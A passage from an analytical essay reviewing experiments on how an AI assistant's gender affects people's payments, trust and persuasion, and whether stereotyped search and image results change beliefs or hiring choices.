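A larger problem is that there was only one Johan and one Johanna. They differed in name, voice and appearance (IBTimes UK, *AI Gender Pay Gap Exposed as Female-Looking Agent Is Paid 10.25% Less*, 2026), but any two characters also differ in ways unrelated to gender. One may look friendlier, older or better animated. Suppose designers made many avatars of the same gender, and the average payments to them had a standard deviation of 30 centimes. The typical gap between two avatars picked at random would then be about 42 centimes (30 × √2), with no effect of gender. Recruiting more participants wouldn't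 solve this, because they would all meet the same two characters.

Participants in the study also thought Johanna less human-like than Johan, and generally gave more money and credit to human-like assistants than to the chatbot or the robot. If Johanna's face or movements were slightly less convincing, that alone could have lowered her pay. Stereotypes could also have made participants see her as less human, but the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Johanna's lower rating contrasts with earlier research, as Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) report in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* that people generally perceive female bots as more human-like than male ones.

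Many participants paid human-looking assistants more but denied that the assistants' appearance had influenced them. Participants in the 1997 experiment also denied that a voice's gender mattered. A company that only asks customers whether they care about an assistant's gender may therefore learn little about how they will behave.

### A label without a face or voice

Removing the avatar avoids some of these problems. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), Bazazi and colleagues identified partners in an online game only by labels giving their gender and whether they were human or AI. They recruited 402 people in the UK in July 2023 and published the design in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

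The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. Both do fairly well if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, that player does worst and the other does best. Participants played for real money and earned an average bonus of £3.91.

A player may refuse to cooperate either to exploit a partner they expect to cooperate or to protect themselves from one they expect to refuse. Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* reports that participants were more likely to exploit AI partners labelled female and to distrust those labelled male. They treated human partners with the same labels similarly, although LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025) adds that they exploited female-labelled AI more than female-labelled humans.

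This result fits the smaller payments to Johanna, since in both experiments people kept more for themselves when the machine was female. It is also better evidence about gender, because a label has no accent or facial expression. But when participants know almost nothing else about a partner, gender is one of the few things they can react to. Someone using an assistant to book a train has plenty of other information, including whether it found the right train.

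The finding about distrust also suggests that people don't simply treat male machines better. Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) reports that people tended to trust male-presenting assistants more in the virtual office, whereas in the game they trusted male-labelled partners less. An office worker needs to trust that an assistant is competent, while a player needs to trust that a partner won't cheat, so a stereotype of men as capable but selfish would produce both results.

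### Phone calls from a male or female AI

The largest of these experiments found almost no effect of gender. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues there and at Purdue University had AI callers phone about 4,300 US adults and try to change their political views. The researchers wanted to know why much research finds women less persuasive than men in politics.

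Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, explains the two main theories. According to role congruity theory, people expect men and women to be experts on different things, so a woman who talks about defence may seem to lack authority. The other theory is that men and women use different words and differ in pitch, loudness and pace. Word choice and delivery normally go together, and even trained actors find it hard to change one while keeping the other constant in a live conversation.

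An AI caller can separate them, because a computer can give the same words any voice. The researchers first measured each person's views on government spending on defence and on aid to the poor, with three questions on each. They then randomly assigned each person a topic and a male or female voice, balancing men, women and supporters of each party across the groups.

The Russian newspaper *Vek* describes the calls, which lasted two to three minutes. Software turned the person's speech into text for GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and read out the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices. The caller asked about the person's position, then gave several arguments for the opposite one. GPT-4o had the same instructions whichever voice it used. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, but the caller didn't remind them during the call.

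On average, people moved towards the position the caller argued for, and about as far for female voices as for male ones. Since the calls did change people's views, the experiment could have shown a difference between the voices. This is the best evidence here that a female voice doesn't make an assistant generally less persuasive.

Female listeners changed their minds more than male listeners did. Researchers can't assign gender at random, so this difference could come from something else that varies between men and women, such as how firmly they held their original views. Listeners also changed their minds more about defence than about aid to the poor. The researchers assigned the topic at random, so it did affect the results, but the two topics differ in many ways. For example, people may have known less about the defence budget.

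The most interesting result is that the effect of a voice's gender may depend on the position it argues. The research team's own summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and none for male voices. *Vek* describes the effect as small and says it came from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing. This more cautious description seems right, because dividing the calls by voice, topic and position produces many comparisons, and some will show a difference by chance.

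Still, Videira and DeAndrea found the same asymmetry in a different kind of experiment. In both experiments, people's responses to female assistants, but not male ones, depended on what the assistant was doing or arguing for. Ratings of the tutor in 1997 also depended on the subject it taught. No single result is conclusive, but together they make it fairly likely that people hold female assistants to a stereotype more than male ones, at least when judging expertise.

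### Why the results disagree

Some of the conflict comes from sample size. A study that compares two groups of n people will usually detect a difference only if it is at least about

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / n)

where d is measured in standard deviations and "usually" means 80% of the time, at the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

| Study | People per group | Smallest difference usually detected |
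|---|---|---|
| Nass, Moon and Green | about 20 | 0.9 |
| Brünker and colleagues | about 60 | 0.5 |
| Johan and Johanna | 93 and 96 | 0.4 |
| Political phone calls | about 2,150 | 0.09 |

(The formula is for simple comparisons. Measuring the same person's views before and after a call, as Busby's team did, gives somewhat more precision.)

Brünker and colleagues, who found no difference between male and female assistants, could therefore have missed a moderate one. The lack of an overall difference in the phone study is much more informative. A small study can also exaggerate a real effect, because a modest estimate from 40 people wouldn't reach statistical significance and might never be published.

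The outcomes also differ. A listener might find a female caller less authoritative and still accept her point about the defence budget, because the argument is the same in any voice. Dividing money involves no argument, so people's impression of the assistant has more influence on the result. Gender may well affect how generous people are to an assistant but barely affect whether it persuades them.

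Voice quality is the hardest problem to solve, because every recording of a male or female voice also has a particular pitch, age, accent and manner. *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024) tested product recommendations in synthetic voices and found that middle-aged male voices and younger female voices were persuasive and influenced what people chose to buy to a similar degree. An experiment could therefore easily favour women if it used only young voices, or men if it used only middle-aged ones.

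Results can depend heavily on a single recording, as Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*. They tested whether people could hear extroversion in a synthetic voice. They used ElevenLabs to copy the recorded voices of an introvert and an extrovert of each gender, chosen by their answers to a personality questionnaire. Then 388 computing students at Georgia Tech listened to either the two male voices or the two female ones, all reading the same text, and rated how extroverted each sounded.

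The students could tell the female voices apart by extroversion, but not the male ones. If we compare the first ratings of two students, one who heard the first female voice and one who heard the second, the same voice would be rated more extroverted in about 83% of such pairs. For the male voices, the figure is about 49%, no better than chance.

The introverted male voice had a noticeable Southern US accent, which may have affected how outgoing it sounded, and the researchers never checked that the voices differed acoustically as intended. The results therefore don't establish that people pay closer attention to women's personalities. The men's questionnaire scores were further apart (1 and 7, the two extremes) than the women's (2.35 and 7), yet the men's voices were harder to distinguish, so the questionnaire was a poor guide to how someone sounded.

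Hackney and colleagues acknowledge all this and call the study exploratory. They also found that listeners rated the second voice partly by comparison with the first, and that men tended to hear their own personality in the first voice. The second effect was tiny. With a correlation of 0.15, men's own extroversion accounted for about 2% of the variation in their ratings.

Using 14 voices, as the phone study did, is a better safeguard than this design or a single pair of avatars because one unusual voice can't determine the result. The voices also had different accents, which makes it less likely that an effect of accent would be mistaken for an effect of gender.

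### Voices designed to sound neutral

A gender-neutral voice might avoid any stereotypes that people apply to male and female voices. Blakemore describes a test of this idea that Naim Zierau, then at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, worked on. Participants booked a flight or took a financial survey with help from voices of different pitches. They were more likely to call the female-sounding voices "delicate" and "empathetic" and the male-sounding ones "dominant". They consistently assigned a gender even to the neutral voice, although they could have said that they were undecided.

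*Female by Default?* (Tolmeijer, Zierau and colleagues, 2021) reports that its 234 participants trusted the gender-ambiguous voice about as much as the others. This provisionally answers one commercial objection to neutral voices, that users would trust them less. But with so few people spread across several voices, the study could have missed a moderate difference in trust.

Neutrality is also hard to define. The creators of Q, the Danish neutral voice, had more than 4,000 people rate versions of it on a scale from 1 for male to 5 for female, and aimed for the middle. But an average of 3 could mean that ten listeners all chose 3 because they couldn't tell, or that five were sure they heard a man and chose 1 while the other five were sure they heard a woman and chose 5. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to report the spread of the ratings and let people say that they don't know.

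A voice that half of listeners hear as a woman and half as a man could still be useful because, like Google's random assignment of voices, it would prevent one gender from becoming everyone's default. This only works if listeners' guesses about gender don't depend on what the assistant is doing. Bazazi and colleagues note that people often attribute a gender even to systems without explicit gender cues, such as ChatGPT. If people hear the same neutral voice as a woman when it manages a calendar and as a man when it gives tax advice, the stereotype will return even though no designer chose it. Researchers could test this by playing one neutral voice to several groups, changing only the assistant's task, and asking each group who they thought was speaking.

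## Whether stereotyped output changes beliefs or causes harm

Someone who hears a gender-neutral voice as a woman's because it manages a calendar already holds a stereotype. This does not show whether assistants, search engines and image generators create or strengthen such beliefs. People could dislike a stereotyped picture without believing the stereotype, or believe it without treating anyone differently, so each of these effects needs separate evidence.

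### Who finds stereotyped errors harmful

Phone apps that search people's photographs for objects sometimes make mistakes that follow stereotypes. For example, a search for "oven" might return a picture that shows a woman but no oven. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to such errors in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*.

Researchers first asked 80 people in the US which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with men or women. Only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks, seemed stereotyped to more than half of them. Nobody chose a gender for 18 others, including keyboards, although earlier researchers had used a program's errors about keyboards as an example of stereotyping. People who called a stereotype harmful most often said that it discouraged some behaviour, such as a man cooking dinner.

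In the next experiment, 50 women and 50 men rated how personally harmful they found various errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In a larger experiment, 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the errors made them, also from 0 to 9. The table shows how much worse people rated errors that fitted a stereotype than two other kinds. In an error that reverses the stereotype, for example, the system would report an oven that isn't there beside a man.

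| Stereotyped errors compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral errors (100 people) | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Errors that reverse the stereotype (100 people) | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Neutral errors (300 people) | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Errors that reverse the stereotype (300 people) | +0.25 | −0.34 |

Women consistently disliked stereotyped errors more than neutral ones, but by about one point or less on a ten-point scale. Men in the larger experiment disliked reversals most, almost entirely because of items people wear, such as lipstick. For these items, the published estimates imply that men rated reversals about 1 point worse than stereotyped errors, and women rated them about 0.2 points worse. For other objects, men rated the two almost the same.

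Wang and colleagues suggest that men may have felt their masculinity was threatened, or that hostility to trans people played a part, and that developers should give such reactions less weight. That may well be right, but then developers can't decide what to do from ratings of harm alone, because somebody still has to judge which complaints deserve attention.

The experiments also don't show that people notice stereotypes in ordinary use, because the researchers showed them the errors and asked for a rating. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results. Many users may prefer stereotyped pictures. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) varied the share of women on pages of search results, and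 people gave higher ratings to pages that matched the job's usual gender. A company that relied on satisfaction scores could therefore conclude that its stereotyped results were good.

Repeated exposure to a stereotype may be harder on the people it describes. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people who had attended regional universities in South Korea, where many employers and others assume such graduates are less able. The participants tried to make language models produce stereotypes about their group. They reported stress and negative thoughts about the group, but also a sense of empowerment from helping to protect it. An ordinary user who came across the same insult without testing for it might feel the stress but not the empowerment. The researchers had screened out seven applicants with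 signs of traumatic stress, who might have reacted worse.

### Beliefs about familiar jobs

Kay and colleagues also tested whether pictures change what people believe about the workforce. They audited the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations in July 2013. In an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, about 45% of the pictures would show women. They found weaker evidence that the results exaggerated existing majorities.

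For the experiment, people estimated the percentage of women in various US jobs. Two weeks later they saw eight pictures for the same job, with a gender balance that the researchers had chosen, and immediately estimated again. In percentage points, the results fitted

new estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × old estimate + 0.07 × women's share of the pictures

Someone who first estimated 30% would estimate about 31% after seeing only men and 38% after seeing only women. Later work often cites this as a shift of about 7%, which makes the effect sound larger than it is, because a shift that size requires going from no women to all women. The five-point gap in the audit would move an estimate by about a third of a point. If the equation also held for generated pictures, a model that drew 4% of engineers as women instead of the workforce's 19% would move an estimate by about one point.

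The two-week wait came before people saw the pictures, so the experiment can't show how long the shift lasted.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, ran a much larger audit. They collected 349,500 Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. For the 685 occupations with matching US employment figures, the average male share was about 57.5% in the images and 54% in the workforce. They also found stronger gender associations in images than in news text, but that comparison is less direct. They counted faces in the images, whereas for text they measured distances between word embeddings and rescaled the scores to the same range.

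Their experiment avoids this problem. It used a nationally representative sample of 423 Americans. Two groups searched Google for descriptions of 22 occupations per person, one looking for pictures and the other for news text, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

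The picture group's associations were 0.06 stronger than either other group's, on a scale where 0 is no association and 1 is the strongest possible. Reading news text made almost no difference. The effect was much larger for some jobs. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. But someone who sees mostly female models and then says they associate modelling with women may be describing the profession accurately, so an association isn't necessarily a false belief.

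Participants also took an Implicit Association Test that paired men with science and women with the arts. The picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group on the test's standard scale, but not significantly higher than the text group. Three days later, only the picture group still scored significantly above the control group. This is the best evidence of persistence in these experiments, but Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results suggestive, partly because the scores were less stable across their studies than people's stated associations.

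### When people know little about a subject

Pictures influence people's beliefs about a job more when they have never heard of it. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, first audited Google image results for "person" in local languages. They searched from 37 countries in August 2021 and, three months later, from 52. Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, and about half in Iceland and Finland.

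Countries with greater gender inequality tended to have more men in their results. Inequality accounted for about 22% of the variation between countries in the first audit and 25% in the second. This is a correlation, and countries differ in many other ways. The results also fluctuated between audits, with a correlation of 0.60 for the 30 countries in both.

In the main experiment, 130 Americans saw search pages for four obscure jobs, including lapidary (gem cutter) and peruker (wig maker). Some pages showed nine men for every woman, as in Hungary, and others showed equal numbers. Participants then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. They chose the woman 58% of the time after a balanced page and 31% after a mostly male one. In a second experiment, with 137 people, mostly female pages moved beliefs towards women, so pictures can weaken the assumption that a worker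 is male as well as reinforce it.

This effect looks far larger than the seven points Kay and colleagues found, but it was quite reasonable for participants to learn from the pictures, because a person who knows nothing about perukers has no better evidence. Most people have met nurses and teachers, so a page of pictures adds little to what they know about those jobs.

Politics falls in between, because people have a rough idea of who sits in parliament. *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026) audited image results for 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries. Women averaged 29% of the people shown for lower chambers and 28% for upper ones, slightly more than their 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide. Relative to their real share, Google significantly under-represented women in 20 cases and over-represented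 them in 21.

The researchers then showed 607 people in the US and UK either a balanced page or one with nine men for every woman. People who saw the mostly male page underestimated women's share of the lower chamber by 10.9 points on average. Those who saw the balanced page gave estimates close to the true share, although the page showed far more women than either chamber has. This fits the argument that an inaccurate portrayal can leave people with accurate beliefs, but people's estimates had been reasonable before they saw any pictures.

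Another experiment, with 781 Americans, found a similar drop for women, and a drop of about 11 points in the estimated share of non-white politicians when the page showed few of them. But the audit found nothing close to a nine-to-one skew in most countries, so the experiments show how an extreme page could affect people's estimates rather than the usual effect of Google's results.

| Experiment | What people saw | Change in belief | Last measurement |
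|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Familiar jobs, with no women or only women | 7 points | Immediately |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Their own picture searches, or unrelated searches | 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Immediately (3 days for the implicit test) |
| Rohrbach and colleagues | A parliament, with 10% or 50% women | About 11 points | Immediately |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Unknown trades, with 10% or 50% women | 27 points (share of people naming a woman) | Immediately |

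### A result with no change in belief

Wang and colleagues found that stereotyped errors in search results had no significant effect on beliefs or attitudes after correcting for the number of tests. They showed 600 people a page of results with stereotyped, reversed or neutral errors, then measured their beliefs about who uses ovens and who keeps house, their feelings towards women, and their sexist attitudes.

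The design probably made participants unlikely to change their beliefs. Each picture had a label showing whether it really contained the object, so participants knew which results were wrong. In the other experiments, the pictures looked like correct results. People also have a lifetime of experience with ovens, and three incorrect results are unlikely to change their general attitude to women.

The study could also have missed small effects. With about 200 people in each group, it would usually have detected only differences of at least 0.28 standard deviations, and the correction raised that threshold. Its results are evidence against a large, immediate effect from a few visible mistakes, but not against the smaller shifts that Kay and colleagues found.

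### From beliefs to decisions

Changed beliefs matter most if they change how people treat one another. Vlasceanu and Amodio asked participants which of two applicants, a man or a woman, they would hire for each obscure trade. People chose the woman about 24 percentage points more often after seeing a balanced page than after seeing a mostly male one. A later experiment with 128 people compared mostly female pages with mostly male ones and found a similar effect.

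The experiment involved no real hiring, and participants had little information about each applicant beyond a photograph. A real employer would also see qualifications and experience, and would usually know the trade. The experiment shows that a picture of the typical worker can influence a choice when there is little other information. This may be most relevant to quick decisions, such as whose profile to open first.

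Rohrbach and colleagues found a less direct link. People who gave lower estimates of women's share of parliament also thought women less electable, and the researchers calculated that the search page accounted for 0.17 points of this difference on a scale from −5 to 5. But they randomly assigned the pages, not the estimates, so the calculation can't fully rule out that people who were pessimistic about women's chances gave low answers to both questions.

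Wang and colleagues tested a task closer to real work by asking online workers, who often label pictures for machine learning, to tag and caption some. Stereotyped search errors had no significant effect on how the workers described men and women. An effect would have suggested a loop in which a model's errors shape the labels used to train the next model.

Text from a chatbot can have a stronger effect than pictures, at least on what people write with the chatbot's help. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), participants wrote essays recommending an occupation for the subject of a biography. The recommendation matched the stereotype for the subject's gender in 71.4% of essays after exposure to a deliberately biased model, compared with 45.0% in a control group and 39.0% with a neutrally configured model. The odds of a stereotyped recommendation were about four times as high with the biased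 model as with the neutral one.

The participants wrote the final text themselves, so the result reflects their choices as well as the model's output. They could still have borrowed the model's suggestion without changing their own views. To test whether their beliefs changed, researchers would ask them about a new person later, without the chatbot. Even if their beliefs stayed the same, borrowed advice can do harm if a teacher passes it on to a student.

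Essays written with the neutral model recommended typically male occupations for 62% of men and 60% of women. This treats the two groups almost equally and keeps stereotyped recommendations for women low, but it also makes typically male work the default for both.

### Do obedient assistants change how people treat women?

UNESCO's claim that subservient assistants affect how people speak to female voices goes beyond what any of these experiments show. On this view, people who give orders to a female-voiced machine every day, and get polite answers to insults, will come to expect the same from women.

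Experiments on gendered assistants have measured how much people trust, pay or exploit the assistant, not how they later treat women. Other writers simply assert that the two are linked. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) write in *The Digital Mirror* that submissive replies promote stereotypes of passivity, and cite Fessler's test, which did not study whether the assistants' users changed.

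It is well documented that many assistants had female voices and tolerated abuse. UNESCO infers, without a direct test of users, that repeated contact with such an assistant strengthens an association between women and obedience. The picture experiments make this plausible, though looking at pictures of workers is quite different from talking to a machine.

The last link is the weakest, because it assumes that habits formed with a machine carry over to people. A child who learns that Alexa doesn't need a "please" might become ruder to women, ruder to everyone, or ruder only to machines. Only the first would support UNESCO's claim about gender. A study would therefore need to compare female-voiced assistants with male-voiced ones, because comparing children with and without Alexa couldn't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of having an assistant.

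Children might be more susceptible than adults because they have less experience to weigh against what an assistant teaches them, much as adults relied on pictures to learn about perukers (wig makers). But children also have mothers, teachers and friends, who give them far more evidence about women than a smart speaker does. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are not empirical evidence.

Comparing families by the voice they use wouldn't show whether the voice affects how children speak to women and men, because parents who switch Siri to a male voice may also teach their children different things about gender. A better test would randomly assign families a male or female voice for several months, then have observers who didn't know which voice each child had heard record how the child spoke to women and men.

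Google's random assignment of voices may have made such a study possible. Where one voice was male and the other female, researchers could compare people by the voice they were first assigned, even if some later changed it. They would need Google's cooperation and a measure of behaviour away from the assistant.

### What an hour can't show about ten years

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of exposure, but people may use search engines and assistants for decades. Kay and colleagues mention cultivation theory, which holds that years of watching television shape what viewers believe about the world. A small immediate effect could likewise grow with repeated exposure, or it could disappear within a day.

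Suppose that someone thinks 30% of the workers in a job are women, and that each page of pictures moves this estimate 7% of the way towards the share shown. If every page shows 10% women, the estimate changes as follows:

| Pages seen | If each change lasts | If each change fades before the next page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 10 | 19.7% | 28.6% |
| 50 | 10.5% | 28.6% |

An experiment that stops after one page can't show which of these two outcomes would follow. The real outcome is probably somewhere between them, because people also meet workers, read the news and see pictures that contradict the first ones.

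There is some evidence that beliefs don't drift far from reality. Real employment figures accounted for about 72% of the variation in the estimates that Kay and colleagues collected before showing any pictures, even though participants had presumably seen years of television and search results. But the search results were also fairly close to reality, so this was an easy test. Image generators that draw almost every engineer as a man would be a harder test, especially if their pictures spread through advertisements and textbooks.

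Laboratory conditions can also exaggerate an effect. Rohrbach and colleagues made participants look at the page for at least 20 seconds, whereas someone searching for a picture for a presentation may hardly notice the other results. Some of the experiments also asked the same question before and after, which gives people a hint about what the researchers expect. Generated pictures might have even less influence because their users know that the people in them don't exist, though a reader who later sees one in an article may not know this.

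Wang and colleagues suggest long-term observational studies, because harms that come from many parts of society may be too diffuse for an experiment to detect. But these studies are hard to interpret because heavy users of a product differ from light users in other ways, and almost nobody in a rich country has avoided online pictures altogether. Randomly varying a product's defaults for months would give clearer answers, but usually only the companies can do that.

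### Acting before the evidence is in

Part of the case for precaution is that if stereotyped output changed one hiring choice in every thousand, it could affect many people in a country with millions of hires a year. But an experiment would need about four million people in each group to detect a change that small in an evenly split choice. Waiting for proof could therefore mean waiting indefinitely, while the existing design continues to have whatever effect it has. Women's dislike of stereotyped errors is also a harm in itself, and researchers have already measured it.

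Sean Munson, one of Kay's co-authors, held a milder version of this position. He said in the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) that designers might reach different conclusions, but he would feel better if they knew the consequences and chose deliberately.

One argument for waiting to correct stereotyped output is that corrections can cause problems too. People rated search results lower when the pictures went against a job's usual gender, and Google's attempt to vary the people in Gemini's pictures produced historically inaccurate images. A company might also put its effort into pictures of engineers and fail to check a tool that ranks real job applicants. If stereotyped output turns out to have a negligible long-term effect on beliefs, users will have put up with these problems for little benefit.

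The evidence needed to justify a change to a system should depend on the change. Assigning an assistant's first voice at random, or having it object to abuse, takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so a plausible risk of harm seems reason enough to do it. Secretly rewriting millions of image requests has already caused documented harm, so a company should do it only after showing that the resulting pictures improve people's beliefs or how they treat one another.
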